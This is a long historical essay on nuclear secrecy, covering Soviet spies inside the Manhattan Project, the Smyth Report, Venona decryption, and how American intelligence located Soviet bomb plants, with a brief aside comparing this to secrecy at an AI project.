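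The gap in published research was easy to see. TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was coming out once a month instead of twice. Newspaper coverage also fell, and after Pearl Harbor, mentions of the "uranium atom" almost disappeared from the New York Times until 1944. The paper mentioned actual atom smashers four times and a racehorse named Atom Smasher five times.

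In 1940 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant at Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how Western physicists had responded. He found no response in the foreign journals and nothing else about fission. The field's best-known physicists had stopped writing about it. Flyorov wrote to Soviet science officials and then to Stalin, in a letter usually dated to April 1942. He argued that the silence was the best evidence that scientists abroad were working hard on the problem, and urged the government to start building a uranium bomb.

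Soviet intelligence already had better evidence than this letter, which popular accounts sometimes credit with starting the Soviet programme. The letter may still have helped. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, note that John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, had passed on the Maud Report, a British study of the bomb's feasibility, in the autumn of 1941. The programme also did not begin until ten months after Flyorov's letter.

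His reasoning is still impressive because he had no access to secrets. He knew who should have been publishing and on what subjects, so he could tell that something had stopped them. He might have been wrong about the cause, since many American physicists had left their laboratories to work on radar, which would also have reduced the number of papers. But radar work alone would probably not have stopped publication so completely across a whole field just when it had become the most exciting in physics.

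Any project that recruits well-known experts has this problem, including an AI project whose researchers stop publishing. Managers could ask their scientists to keep publishing on harmless subjects, but this would take time away from the secret work, and colleagues might wonder why a leading researcher had switched to a dull subject. A project that can do without famous experts can avoid most of the risk by hiring unknown ones.

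### Fogged film

Some clues were physical. In the autumn of 1945 Kodak found that some of its X-ray film had fogged before use. Julian Webb, a physicist at the company, traced the damage to slightly radioactive cardboard packaging from a mill in Vincennes, Indiana, more than 1,000 miles from the site of the July test in New Mexico. Radium had caused similar trouble before, but this contamination decayed far too quickly to be radium. Webb identified it as cerium-141, which fission produces. Fallout from the test had drifted east and contaminated the river water the mill used.

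Webb already knew about the bomb by then, which must have helped him recognise the cause. If the test had still been secret, a company that only wanted clean packaging would have had evidence of a nuclear explosion.

### The Smyth Report

Groves expected reporters and his own scientists to start talking after Hiroshima and had prepared for it. Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of Princeton's physics department and a consultant to the Manhattan Project, had been writing an account of the project for the government to publish. War Department guards sat outside his office, according to *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025).

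The government released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, before the war was over. Its intended title was so sensitive that officials planned to stamp it on the copies at the last moment. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) explains that in the rush they hardly used the stamp, which left the report with only its long, bureaucratic subtitle.

Groves had several reasons to publish the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945). Bernstein writes that Groves wanted to account for the vast sums the project had spent. Many of the scientists thought that citizens of a democracy needed the basic facts about such a weapon. In his foreword, Groves wrote that there was no reason to keep the project's administrative history and basic science from the public, but he warned that anyone who disclosed more would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The report therefore showed employees and journalists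 how much they could say.

It described in general terms how uranium-235 and plutonium were made, but did not mention implosion. Graham adds that it concentrated on physics and left out much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, and calls it a successful misinformation campaign. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, objected in a published reply that everything in it was accurate. "Misinformation" does seem too strong for a report whose preface warned readers that secrecy had affected its content and emphasis.

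Careful readers could fill in some of the gaps. A group of University of Pennsylvania physicists, who had worked on radar and sonar rather than the bomb, held seminars on the physics behind the report and wrote a book about it. In another reply to Graham, one member's son recalls that security concerns delayed the book from 1946 to 1948 and that officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion.

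Soviet readers were just as careful. The August edition mentioned that an unforeseen effect of fission products had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The edition that Princeton University Press published in September omitted this sentence. The Russian translation mostly followed the September edition but included the missing sentence. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that a Soviet expert had studied the report in great detail. By deleting the sentence, the Americans had probably drawn attention to it.

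People disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union. Graham thinks it made a bomb harder for other countries to build. Leo Szilard thought it clearly showed "the road along which any other nations will have to travel". The historian Michael Gordin, who studied the Soviet programme for his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, is closer to Szilard. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, he said that espionage was important, but less so than people tend to think, because so much was openly available. Soviet engineers learned from the report how many plants they needed and in what order the processes came, and it served as a basic manual for factory workers.

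Gordin accepts that the report could not replace the spies' information about implosion. But Soviet officials could print it in Russian and give it to anyone who needed it, while Beria let only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies see the stolen material. Each of them had to sign an affidavit promising not to pass it on.

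## Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project

The stolen papers Beria guarded closely came from people who worked on the Manhattan Project. Historians know of four Soviet agents at Los Alamos and several more at other sites. They worked for two rival services, the KGB (which had other names in the 1940s) and the GRU, the Red Army's intelligence branch.

Moscow sent the KGB's New York officers the names of leading American scientists to approach, but the officers failed to recruit any of them, according to the historian John Earl Haynes in the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017). Oppenheimer brushed them off for years. Most of the agents the KGB eventually got either volunteered or came through a relative or friend.

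### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled from the Nazis to Britain in 1933. The British interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, but the next year they cleared him to work on Tube Alloys, their own bomb project, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history blog. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* puts his offer to help the Soviets in 1942, while Haynes puts it in 1943.

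At the end of 1943 Fuchs came to New York with a group of British scientists. He worked there on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr 2020) reports that Fuchs developed the theory of the control system for the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge.

The GRU now handed Fuchs over to the KGB, along with a plan for meeting his new courier, who would carry his material to Soviet officers. Fuchs was to stand at a New York address holding a book and a tennis ball, and the courier was to wear gloves and carry a third glove. KGB officers complained to each other that they could not think of a dumber plan. But in February 1944 Fuchs and the courier, an American chemist called Harry Gold, found each other without trouble.

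Fuchs and Gold lost touch when Fuchs moved to Los Alamos later that year. For months the KGB did not know where Fuchs was, and he did not know whom to contact. Beyond this interruption, the laboratory's isolation gave little protection against him. Gold found him again when Fuchs visited his sister, and Gold then travelled to New Mexico to collect his reports.

Fuchs was a senior scientist in the Theoretical Division and one of the few people who thoroughly understood implosion. He attended technical meetings across the laboratory and knew something about every major part of its work. After the war he became a senior physicist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment, and kept spying. He gave the Soviets an account of American ideas for a hydrogen bomb in 1948 and broke off contact in 1949.

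Fuchs spied out of conviction. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes his confession, in which he described setting up "two separate compartments" in his mind, one where he could have honest friendships and another where he watched for danger. He called this "a controlled schizophrenia". His friends at Los Alamos had suspected nothing. On 1 March 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum available because spying for a wartime ally was not high treason. He served about nine years and moved to East Germany.

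### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18, and his professors recommended him to the project. He learned its purpose only when he reached Los Alamos, where he became a junior scientist working on the plutonium bomb. In the autumn of 1944, when he was 19 and on leave in New York, he went looking for a Soviet intelligence officer. Haynes says Hall had great difficulty finding one, since nobody could walk into an embassy and ask.

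Hall's former college roommate made the first trip to New Mexico to collect his information, and Lona Cohen, an American who worked for the KGB, later took over as his courier. Like Fuchs, Hall told the Soviets that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium and that they would need implosion.

In the 1990s Hall said he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb. Wellerstein is suspicious of this account because Hall gave it half a century later, and thinks a clever teenager's arrogance may have mattered as much as his politics. The American government released the evidence against Hall in 1995. In 1997 he partly admitted what he had done, and he died in 1999 without being charged.

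The KGB tried to protect Hall even after the Cold War. In the early 1990s, some of its former officers published memoirs about a Los Alamos agent called Perseus, whose life did not match Hall's. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) concludes that Perseus never existed and that the story was meant to mislead anyone looking for Hall.

### David Greenglass

Greenglass had dropped out of engineering school and become a machinist. The Army drafted him and put him in the Special Engineer Detachment, which supplied the Manhattan Project with technically skilled soldiers. By luck he ended up at Los Alamos, where he machined models for the explosive lenses, charges shaped to focus an implosion onto the plutonium.

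David Greenglass was a communist, and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a large Soviet network that stole industrial and military secrets. When Greenglass told his wife, Ruth, that he was on a big project in New Mexico, Rosenberg guessed what the project was. Rosenberg could not go there because Army counterintelligence knew he was a communist. But a soldier's wife could visit without attracting attention, so the Rosenbergs recruited Ruth, and she recruited her husband late in 1944.

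Ruth then rented an apartment in Albuquerque, where Greenglass spent his weekend passes. Gold met him there in June 1945 and collected information about the lenses. Greenglass also gave the Soviets part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. He confessed in June 1950, within a day or two of being confronted, and testified against Rosenberg to protect himself and Ruth. He served nearly ten years in prison. The government executed Julius Rosenberg and his wife, Ethel, in 1953.

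### Oscar Seborer

Seborer came from a family of New York communists and had studied electrical engineering. He joined the same Army detachment as Greenglass, served at Oak Ridge, and arrived at Los Alamos on 21 December 1944. His group made the electrical circuit that fired all the bomb's detonators at the same instant. He also helped measure the ground shock from the July 1945 test. His managers thought so highly of him that two groups competed for his time.

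Seborer's contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. In 1951, while the Rosenbergs were under sentence of death, Seborer sailed for Europe with his brother, his sister-in-law and her mother. They had bought their tickets more than four months ahead, and they travelled as tourists for about a year before disappearing into the Soviet bloc. No one was investigating him for espionage, though Navy security officers had doubted his loyalty, only because of his communist associations.

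The FBI learned what Oscar Seborer had done through Jack Childs, an American communist who secretly worked for the bureau. In late 1954 Childs noticed that Needleman was anxious for news of the Seborers, and kept asking him why. In November 1955 Needleman wrote down their names, added that Oscar had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper.

The FBI could not question many people without making Needleman suspect Childs, one of its best sources on the Communist Party. Seborer was also out of its reach, since by 1964 he and the other subjects of the case had been in the Soviet bloc for twelve years. The FBI's New York office proposed closing the case that year, but an assistant director ordered regular reviews "to insure that the subjects do not escape". Seborer died in Moscow in 2015, and the public learned about him only in 2019, when Klehr and Haynes pieced the story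 together from FBI files.

Nobody has found a record of what Seborer passed on. According to a 1947 KGB message, his group "had hardly been used for work", but he may have given the GRU information before the KGB took over, and in 1964 the Soviet government gave him a medal. The New York Times suggested in 2020 that he had probably known more than the other three agents. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, rejects this, arguing that Seborer knew some of the bomb's electronics well, but little about its explosives and nothing about making its fuel. Carr seems right about what Seborer's job allowed him to see, but can only infer from that what he stole.

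### Agents at other sites

Clarence Hiskey, a chemist, worked on the project at Columbia University and then in Chicago. In 1941 he met Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living illegally in the United States. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) reports that Adams sent Moscow nearly 5,000 pages in 1944, along with samples of uranium and beryllium. Hiskey probably supplied most of this, but Adams may have had another source in Chicago. The KGB had not been told that Hiskey already worked for the GRU, so it spent years trying to recruit him and could not understand why such a keen communist refused.

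Army investigators saw Hiskey with Adams in 1944. They called Hiskey up as a reserve officer and sent him to a base near the Arctic Circle, which stopped the spying without a trial that might have publicised the bomb. No one ever charged him with espionage, because the best evidence came from illegal searches.

Russell McNutt, a civil engineer and a friend of Rosenberg's, worked in a New York office, where he helped design the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Both his employer and the KGB wanted him to move to Tennessee. He refused because he had invested in a summer resort and did not want to live somewhere so barren. Oak Ridge's isolation may therefore have limited what he saw.

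George Koval was the only one of these agents who was a trained spy before he joined the project. Born in America, he moved to the Soviet Union with his parents as a young man, took an engineering degree in Moscow and joined the GRU, which sent him back to the United States under his own name. The Army drafted him, noticed his high technical scores and assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then in Ohio. He supplied information on plutonium production and on polonium, which helped start the bomb's chain reaction. He returned to Moscow years before the FBI suspected him.

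Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked at the allied laboratory in Montreal. In 1945 he gave reports and tiny samples of uranium to the GRU. That September Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed Nunn May. In 1946 a British court sentenced Nunn May to ten years in prison.

### How codebreakers found Fuchs but could not convict Hall

American and British codebreakers exposed Fuchs through Venona, their secret programme to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a code book, then added random numbers from a pad. Each page was safe to use only once, but in 1942 Soviet printers produced many pages twice.

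If two messages, *a* and *b*, use the same pad numbers, *k*, subtracting one from the other removes them:

(*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*

Codebreakers could then test likely words against the difference and reconstruct the code book. The work was very slow, and they read only some of the cables, years after the Soviets had sent them.

A few weeks after the Soviet bomb test of August 1949, codebreakers decrypted a 1944 message showing that someone had sent Moscow important scientific information about the bomb, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. The FBI needed to find a senior scientist who had moved from New York to Los Alamos, which left few candidates. One was Rudolf Peierls, Fuchs's mentor, who had a Russian wife. But another cable pointed away from him because it reported that the agent had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister at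 a time when Peierls was at Los Alamos.

Fuchs's importance made him easier to identify than Seborer. The codebreakers never read the KGB's 1947 message about Seborer. It described a former Los Alamos employee who was probably at university, which would have fitted thousands of the project's veterans.

British investigators still needed Fuchs to confess because, according to the intelligence-history blog Coldspur, they could not use Venona in court without revealing it. Coldspur adds that some officials wanted to move him quietly to a regional university instead. Fuchs denied everything at first, then confessed after a few interviews. He did not know Gold's name, but his description of him matched a man the FBI already suspected of industrial espionage. Agents searched Gold's home, found a map of Santa Fe and asked what he had been doing there, and he confessed too.

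Gold could then lead investigators to Greenglass because of a Soviet mistake. A courier should not know two agents at the same place, but the KGB was short of couriers and had told Gold to visit Greenglass on his trip to see Fuchs. Haynes thinks there would have been no Rosenberg case without that mistake.

Hall escaped prosecution because the KGB had followed its own need-to-know rule in his case. Gold had never met him, so he could not testify against him. By the early 1950s the FBI was fairly sure of Hall's guilt from Venona, but it had no evidence it could show a jury, and Hall did not confess. He had also left weapons work, so investigators had less reason to risk exposing Venona.

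| Agent | Began helping the Soviets | Investigators identified him | Delay | Public learned of his spying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1942 or 1943 | 1949 | 6 to 7 years | 1950 |
| Hall | Autumn 1944 | About 1950 | About 6 years | 1995 |
| Greenglass | Late 1944 | June 1950 | About 5½ years | 1950 |
| Seborer | By 1945 | 1955 | About 10 years | 2019 |

All four had stopped working at Los Alamos by the time anyone identified them. Meanwhile, American officials kept trying to protect secrets they had already lost. When Kurchatov asked for several tons of uranium compounds under the wartime aid programme, Groves worried that refusing would reveal American interest in uranium, so he sent 1,000 pounds of uranium salts and a little metal. Schweber and colleagues note that the shipment helped Kurchatov's experiments, and that Stalin already knew about the project Groves was trying to hide.

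The table includes only agents who have been identified, so the shares calculated from it are minimums. Venona contains cover names that nobody has matched to real people, and very little has come out of the GRU's archives. Four of the roughly 2,500 people at Los Alamos are known to have been agents, or about one in 600. For the whole American project, the figure is seven of about 485,000, or about one in 70,000.

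### Why security failed

Groves never investigated Fuchs. He accepted an assurance from British officials that MI5 had cleared every member of their mission. MI5 knew about Fuchs's communist past but wanted to keep a talented physicist, and it did not warn the Americans. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission cleared Fuchs for another visit sixteen days after the British asked.

The shortage of talent also affected American hiring. One of Hiskey's former professors told Army investigators that Hiskey was "an out-and-out Red", but Hiskey still got his post at Columbia. Refusing every scientist with communist ties would have excluded many people who never spied, and it might not have stopped Hall, who was barely out of school and had little past to investigate.

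Scarce talent is a weaker excuse for admitting Greenglass, Seborer and Koval, because the project could have replaced any of them more easily than Fuchs. The Army chose them for their skills and apparently did not look closely at their families or, in Koval's case, at several years missing from his history.

Rivalry between the Army and the FBI made matters worse. The Army ran security for the project and did not tell the FBI that the project existed, so the bureau took a couple of years to find out. In 1944 both services were following Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, without knowing about each other. When Kamen had lunch with a Soviet diplomat who was really a KGB officer, the two teams collided in the restaurant doorway. The project still dismissed Kamen, who said he had discussed only nuclear medicine, so it is hard to show that the rivalry let any particular agent escape.

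American counterintelligence's priorities probably mattered more. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History that counterintelligence worried most about Germany, then about Japan and Italy, and ranked the Soviet Union fourth. This was reasonable during a war with the first three. The FBI moved its main effort to Soviet spying only at the end of the war, after Elizabeth Bentley, who had run dozens of sources in the American government for the KGB, confessed to the bureau.

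Much of the daily security work at Los Alamos also went into preventing careless talk. Wellerstein points out that the security staff caught no spies there despite their censorship. Fuchs gave his papers to Gold in person.

Investigators did better when they watched the Soviet side. FBI microphones in the house of Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organiser in California, recorded Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist, offering to help the Soviet Union. The project removed him before he went to Los Alamos. Kamen also came under suspicion because of the people he met. Couriers made such contacts much harder to detect. The FBI might notice a weapons scientist having lunch with a Soviet official, but it had no reason to notice him with Gold, whom Wellerstein describes as completely inconspicuous.

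### Was the open laboratory to blame?

Openness at Los Alamos did not cause these six men to spy. Scientists there heard about work outside their own groups at a weekly colloquium, but Greenglass and Seborer, as technicians, could not attend. Hiskey, McNutt and Koval worked in places with much stricter compartmentalization, and Fuchs was already spying in New York before he came to Los Alamos.

Looser compartmentalization at Los Alamos could still have given the spies more to steal. This is most plausible for Hall, who was a junior scientist and might have learned less about the whole bomb under Groves's usual rules. Those rules would have restricted Fuchs less, because his own job was to work out how implosion behaved.

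Compartmentalization limited what the technicians could learn. Carr doubts that Seborer could have obtained important documents from other divisions, and Seborer's work did not require him to know how to make plutonium. But the laboratory's postwar security chief, Ralph Carlisle Smith, thought that someone in Seborer's last division who knew a little nuclear physics could have deduced how implosion worked. The rules also let staff leave a safe open while an authorised person watched it.

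Hiskey's case reflects worse on compartmentalization. He saw only part of the project, but that part may have filled thousands of pages, and the Soviets could combine what he saw with reports from the agents at Los Alamos. Closing the colloquium might have reduced what Hall could report, but it would have hindered the work somewhat, and the Soviets would still have had Fuchs as a source.

### What the Soviet Union gained

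The spies told Moscow how far the Americans had got. Before the Potsdam meeting, a report to Beria said that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July 1945 and expected an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was at least four times as powerful as expected. The historian David Holloway describes the report in the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). He has seen no document showing that the Soviets knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

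The most important technical finding the spies passed on was that a plutonium gun would fail. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test at the time, so the warning let them start on implosion years before they could have discovered the problem themselves. Both Fuchs and Hall reported it, which made it easier to believe. Greenglass, a machinist, described the explosive lenses.

Gordin and Holloway disagree about how much detail the spies passed on. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that Fuchs and Hall conveyed the basic idea of implosion, without scales or formulas. Holloway thinks Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description of the bomb. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) similarly mentions the bomb's components and important dimensions. Holloway's account fits better with what happened next, because the Soviets could hardly have copied the American design from a basic idea. Yuli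 Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

The quantity of material is less revealing. Gordin counts about 1,000 pages of very pertinent information from the spies, but Adams alone sent nearly five times that many pages in one year. Most of what the spies sent must therefore have been less useful.

Spying must have helped the Soviets avoid some of America's mistakes, but the totals do not support Haynes's larger claim that it let them build a bomb with a fraction of the money, time and manpower. Holloway cites official Soviet figures showing that more than 600,000 people were involved in 1951. Even without some 300,000 who were looking for uranium or mining it, that is more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The Soviet crash programme also took four years from August 1945, slightly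 longer than the American one.

Spies could not supply the materials, and the Soviet programme began expanding without knowing where it would find enough uranium. In 1945 Khariton helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. He later said Kurchatov thought it saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. If so, the find saved about as much time as some experts credit to Fuchs.

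### How much time spying saved

Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without spying the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History cites experts who credit Fuchs with saving the Soviet program one to two years. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly Soviet scientists would have solved problems without the answers that spies gave them.

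Gordin thinks the saving was smaller, because checking the stolen information used up much of the time it saved. Beria had suspected from the start that the British reports were a trap. Only he and Kurchatov saw all the intelligence. They had it verified by separate teams, some including German scientists, who didn't know where it came from. Soviet scientists admired Kurchatov's intuition for years before they learned that some of his insights came from spies.

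The Soviets' caution with espionage material was sensible, as their work on the hydrogen bomb showed. Officials gave Fuchs's 1948 material to one group of physicists and kept it from another, which included Andrei Sakharov. The design Fuchs had described turned out to be unworkable. Sakharov's group developed a different design, which the Soviets tested in 1953.

But much of the checking was work the Soviets would have had to do anyway. A team that had never heard of implosion would still have needed to measure plutonium and test explosives, and it might first have wasted months on a gun design. So the need to check the spies' information reduced the time it saved, but not to zero.

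Judging by when the Soviets began producing bomb fuel, their first test would probably have come at least a year later without espionage. Their plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so they could not have tested a simple uranium gun bomb before then. They would probably have discovered that a gun design would not work with plutonium only after their first production reactor started in 1948. The Americans needed about a year to build a working implosion bomb after that discovery, with most of the world's best bomb physicists in one place. Soviet designers might have needed longer, which would put their first test in 1950 or 1951, slightly earlier than Holloway's estimate.

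## What American intelligence learned about the closed cities

The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised American intelligence, which had been searching for the Soviet bomb programme since the end of the war. The closed cities therefore had to hide from a rich, determined rival that knew roughly what it was looking for, whereas the Manhattan Project never faced such a rival in Germany. Some of the cities' secrets stayed hidden from American intelligence for decades, and others for only a few years.

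### The wrong date

In October 1946 American analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that more analysis made the forecast worse. By July 1948 the analysts thought the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date was mid-1950. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The CIA's director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months", but the test came about ten months before even the earliest date.

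The analysts had based their reasoning mainly on the supply of uranium. The United States and Britain had taken control of the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining low-grade deposits that Western analysts knew nothing about.

Better evidence came in December 1946, when an engineer reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. The works was soon sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. A source at Bitterfeld then obtained shipping papers for three wagonloads bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German specialists were making uranium. Analysts calculated that the calcium shipments could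 yield 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and inferred that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors. They dismissed the idea because they estimated that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore.

Soviet secrecy hid the mines, but the analysts had known about the calcium for more than two years, so much of the mistake was their own. They had also judged Soviet progress by the American project, without knowing how much Fuchs and Hall had helped the Soviets.

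### Dust on a filter

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. According to Burr (2009) at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the filters set off the detection system's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111, but this time chemists found fresh fission products. Samples from more flights and from rainwater showed that the explosive was plutonium with uranium around it, and that it had gone off in the last days of August.

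Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA's estimating office had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, because it had so little contact with the scientific work.

The Soviet leadership had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid spurring the Americans on, and did not know that the Americans could detect it. Moscow later learned from spies at the British embassy how the Americans had done so.

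American scientists learned a good deal from the debris of later tests about the materials, power and efficiency of new Soviet weapons, but not where the plants were. They began to lose this source in 1963, when a treaty moved testing underground. Bukharin notes that by 1965, American estimates of Soviet weapon technology were based almost entirely on tests up to 1962.

### Reading the Germans' mail

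After the war the Soviet programme took in well over a hundred German and Austrian scientists and technicians. Some had volunteered, and Soviet teams had deported others. Western intelligence officers could not reach them but could intercept their letters home. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst whom the Army had sent to Oak Ridge in 1944, describes this intelligence work in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*.

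The letters all carried the same Moscow postbox as a return address, and Soviet censors cut them heavily but left in mentions of the weather. In 1951 British analysts looked for a group of biophysicists by comparing the weather in the letters with Soviet weather charts for the same days. After about a dozen comparisons, only one stretch of the Urals fitted them all.

One of the group had also described his journey there. He changed trains in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow, and reached a large town two days later. The next evening he took a train for five hours, then a bus for two. The analysts checked railway timetables and concluded that he had got off the train at Kyshtym, close to the plutonium complex at Ozersk. The group turned out to be working nearby. Another letter mentioned a solar eclipse, whose timing confirmed that the writer was at Sukhumi, on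 the Black Sea.

The Soviet government kept the foreigners away from weapons work and made them spend a cooling-off period in routine jobs before they went home. This period lasted two years according to Bukharin and three according to Lowenhaupt. At Obninsk, a reactor institute, Soviet managers shut the Germans out of the main work from about 1951, according to *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018).

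Most of the scientists returned to East Germany in 1955, and American and British officers tried to persuade them to defect. Several of the leaders refused, but many of their staff agreed. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run the uranium work at Elektrostal, left when he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. The scientists described uranium production and enrichment in great detail. Their mathematics for gaseous diffusion looked familiar to the Americans, and a comparison with Klaus Fuchs's wartime papers showed that it was Fuchs's work.

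The scientists also identified the site of the enrichment plant as the town now called Novouralsk. Former prisoners of war had heard of the place only as "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk that people drank there.

### A tailor and a fur hat

The American U-2 spy plane could photograph a fenced plant from high overhead, but its best pictures covered a strip only five miles wide. Lowenhaupt, in *Mission to Birch Woods*, recalls how hard it was to choose targets for its flights over Siberia in August 1957. The CIA wanted pictures because it knew so little about the region, but the pilots were unlikely to photograph a plant unless someone could tell them where it was.

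The best witness to Seversk, near Tomsk, was a German prisoner of war who had worked there as a tailor in 1949. He had seen some 12,000 convict labourers pass through a camp bathhouse in eight days, on their way to a fenced area by the river. His Russian supervisor told him the site would be an atomic plant. A CIA officer also obtained a fur hat from a man who had recently lived in Tomsk. Its surface held 50 parts per billion of slightly enriched uranium, which showed no sign of having come from a reactor or fallout and so pointed to an enrichment plant.

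Lowenhaupt aimed the flight at the tailor's fenced area. On 21 August a U-2 photographed a site of about 40 square miles there, with enrichment buildings, reactors and a power station. The Soviet government had tried hard to keep its own prisoners from talking, but it had let the imprisoned tailor go home to West Germany.

The pictures did not show when each plant had started work. Lowenhaupt got many of those dates the following spring from a defector who had been a soldier in a construction brigade at the site. Another flight, meant to cover Zheleznogorsk, failed because of cloud. The CIA already suspected that town, partly because by 1952 every administrative centre in one area near Krasnoyarsk had disappeared from the Soviet police's official published list. A similar absence had led Flyorov to suspect the American project.

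In 1958 the Soviet delegation to a conference in Geneva proudly showed a film about a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia", which gave American intelligence a look inside Seversk. Lowenhaupt, in *Somewhere in Siberia*, says he had tried to memorise the U-2 pictures beforehand, and he matched the reactor area to them within seconds. American engineers photographed the screen. Analysts later counted 2,100 fuel positions on the control panels and used the aerial pictures to work out the scale. The spacing of the fuel rods was close to what they expected in a reactor that made plutonium as well as electricity.

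### A censored photograph

Plants that enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion use enormous amounts of electricity, so their power supply is a guide to their output. The Soviet government kept the Urals power network secret, but in July 1958 the popular magazine *Ogonyok* printed a photograph of the network's control room that showed a large wall diagram of power stations and lines. Censors had covered the names and meters.

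In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's electricity supply, worked out what the diagram meant. Reeves recognised one station because he had seen its line connections in a Soviet trade journal. He identified others using about a hundred Soviet publications, reports from former prisoners and pictures from camera balloons that had drifted across the country. An anniversary book mentioned a new 102-mile line to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured the distance along the railway and found that 102 miles would reach only as far as the enrichment plant at Novouralsk.

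In April 1959 he estimated that the plant received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 per cent, or about half as much as Oak Ridge. A U-2 photographed the plant that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was only about 10 per cent too high.

Estimating enriched uranium production from electricity use was harder. Output depends on power multiplied by the plant's efficiency, so an analyst who guesses twice the true efficiency will estimate twice the true output. To know the efficiency, the CIA would have needed details of the equipment and how the staff ran it, which it could not get from photographs or power lines.

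### The score in 1965

After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, Corona satellites took over the photography. Clouds obscured their pictures too, so in 1961 CIA photo interpreters could use them to trace the Urals power grid only where the sky had been clear.

An American estimate as of mid-1961, summarised in *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), listed two definite enrichment plants, a probable third and two plutonium sites. Analysts had too little evidence to confirm any more plutonium sites, although the plant inside the mountain at Zheleznogorsk had been making plutonium since 1958. Four years after the estimate, they had found every site that made bomb fuel. The table follows Bukharin's assessment.

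| Subject | What American analysts knew by about 1965 |
|---|---|
| Plants making plutonium and enriched uranium | Had identified every production centre |
| Weapon design and assembly | Had identified Sarov, Lesnoy, Trekhgorny and Zarechny |
| Institutes and factories for non-nuclear parts in Moscow and other large cities | Apparently did not know of them |
| Electricity used by the diffusion plants | Had fairly accurate figures |
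| Efficiency of those plants | Were very uncertain |
| Industrial use of centrifuges | Had judged it unlikely |

The institutes probably escaped notice because they looked ordinary. A laboratory that designs detonators needs no cooling lake or 1,000-megawatt power supply, and in Moscow it is one building among thousands. A new, fenced town in a forest looks suspicious in satellite images, so the isolation that kept foreigners and Soviet citizens away from the closed cities also made them easier to spot.

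### The centrifuges

The Soviet Union's greatest success was hiding a switch from gaseous diffusion to gas centrifuges inside a plant the Americans had already found. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which pushes the heavier uranium-238 outwards. It needs far less electricity than gaseous diffusion.

According to Bukharin's *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (2004), the Soviet government decided in October 1955 to build a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges at Novouralsk. The plant started up in 1957. Engineers put the first industrial machines inside an existing diffusion building, where aerial photographs could not show them. A much larger centrifuge plant followed in three stages between 1962 and 1964. In July 1964, American intelligence judged significant centrifuge production unlikely because the Soviet Union had so much diffusion capacity.

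Watching the power supply would not have helped much either. By about 1990, when the Soviet Union had replaced all its diffusion equipment, its enrichment plants used about a tenth as much electricity as before and had two or three times the capacity.

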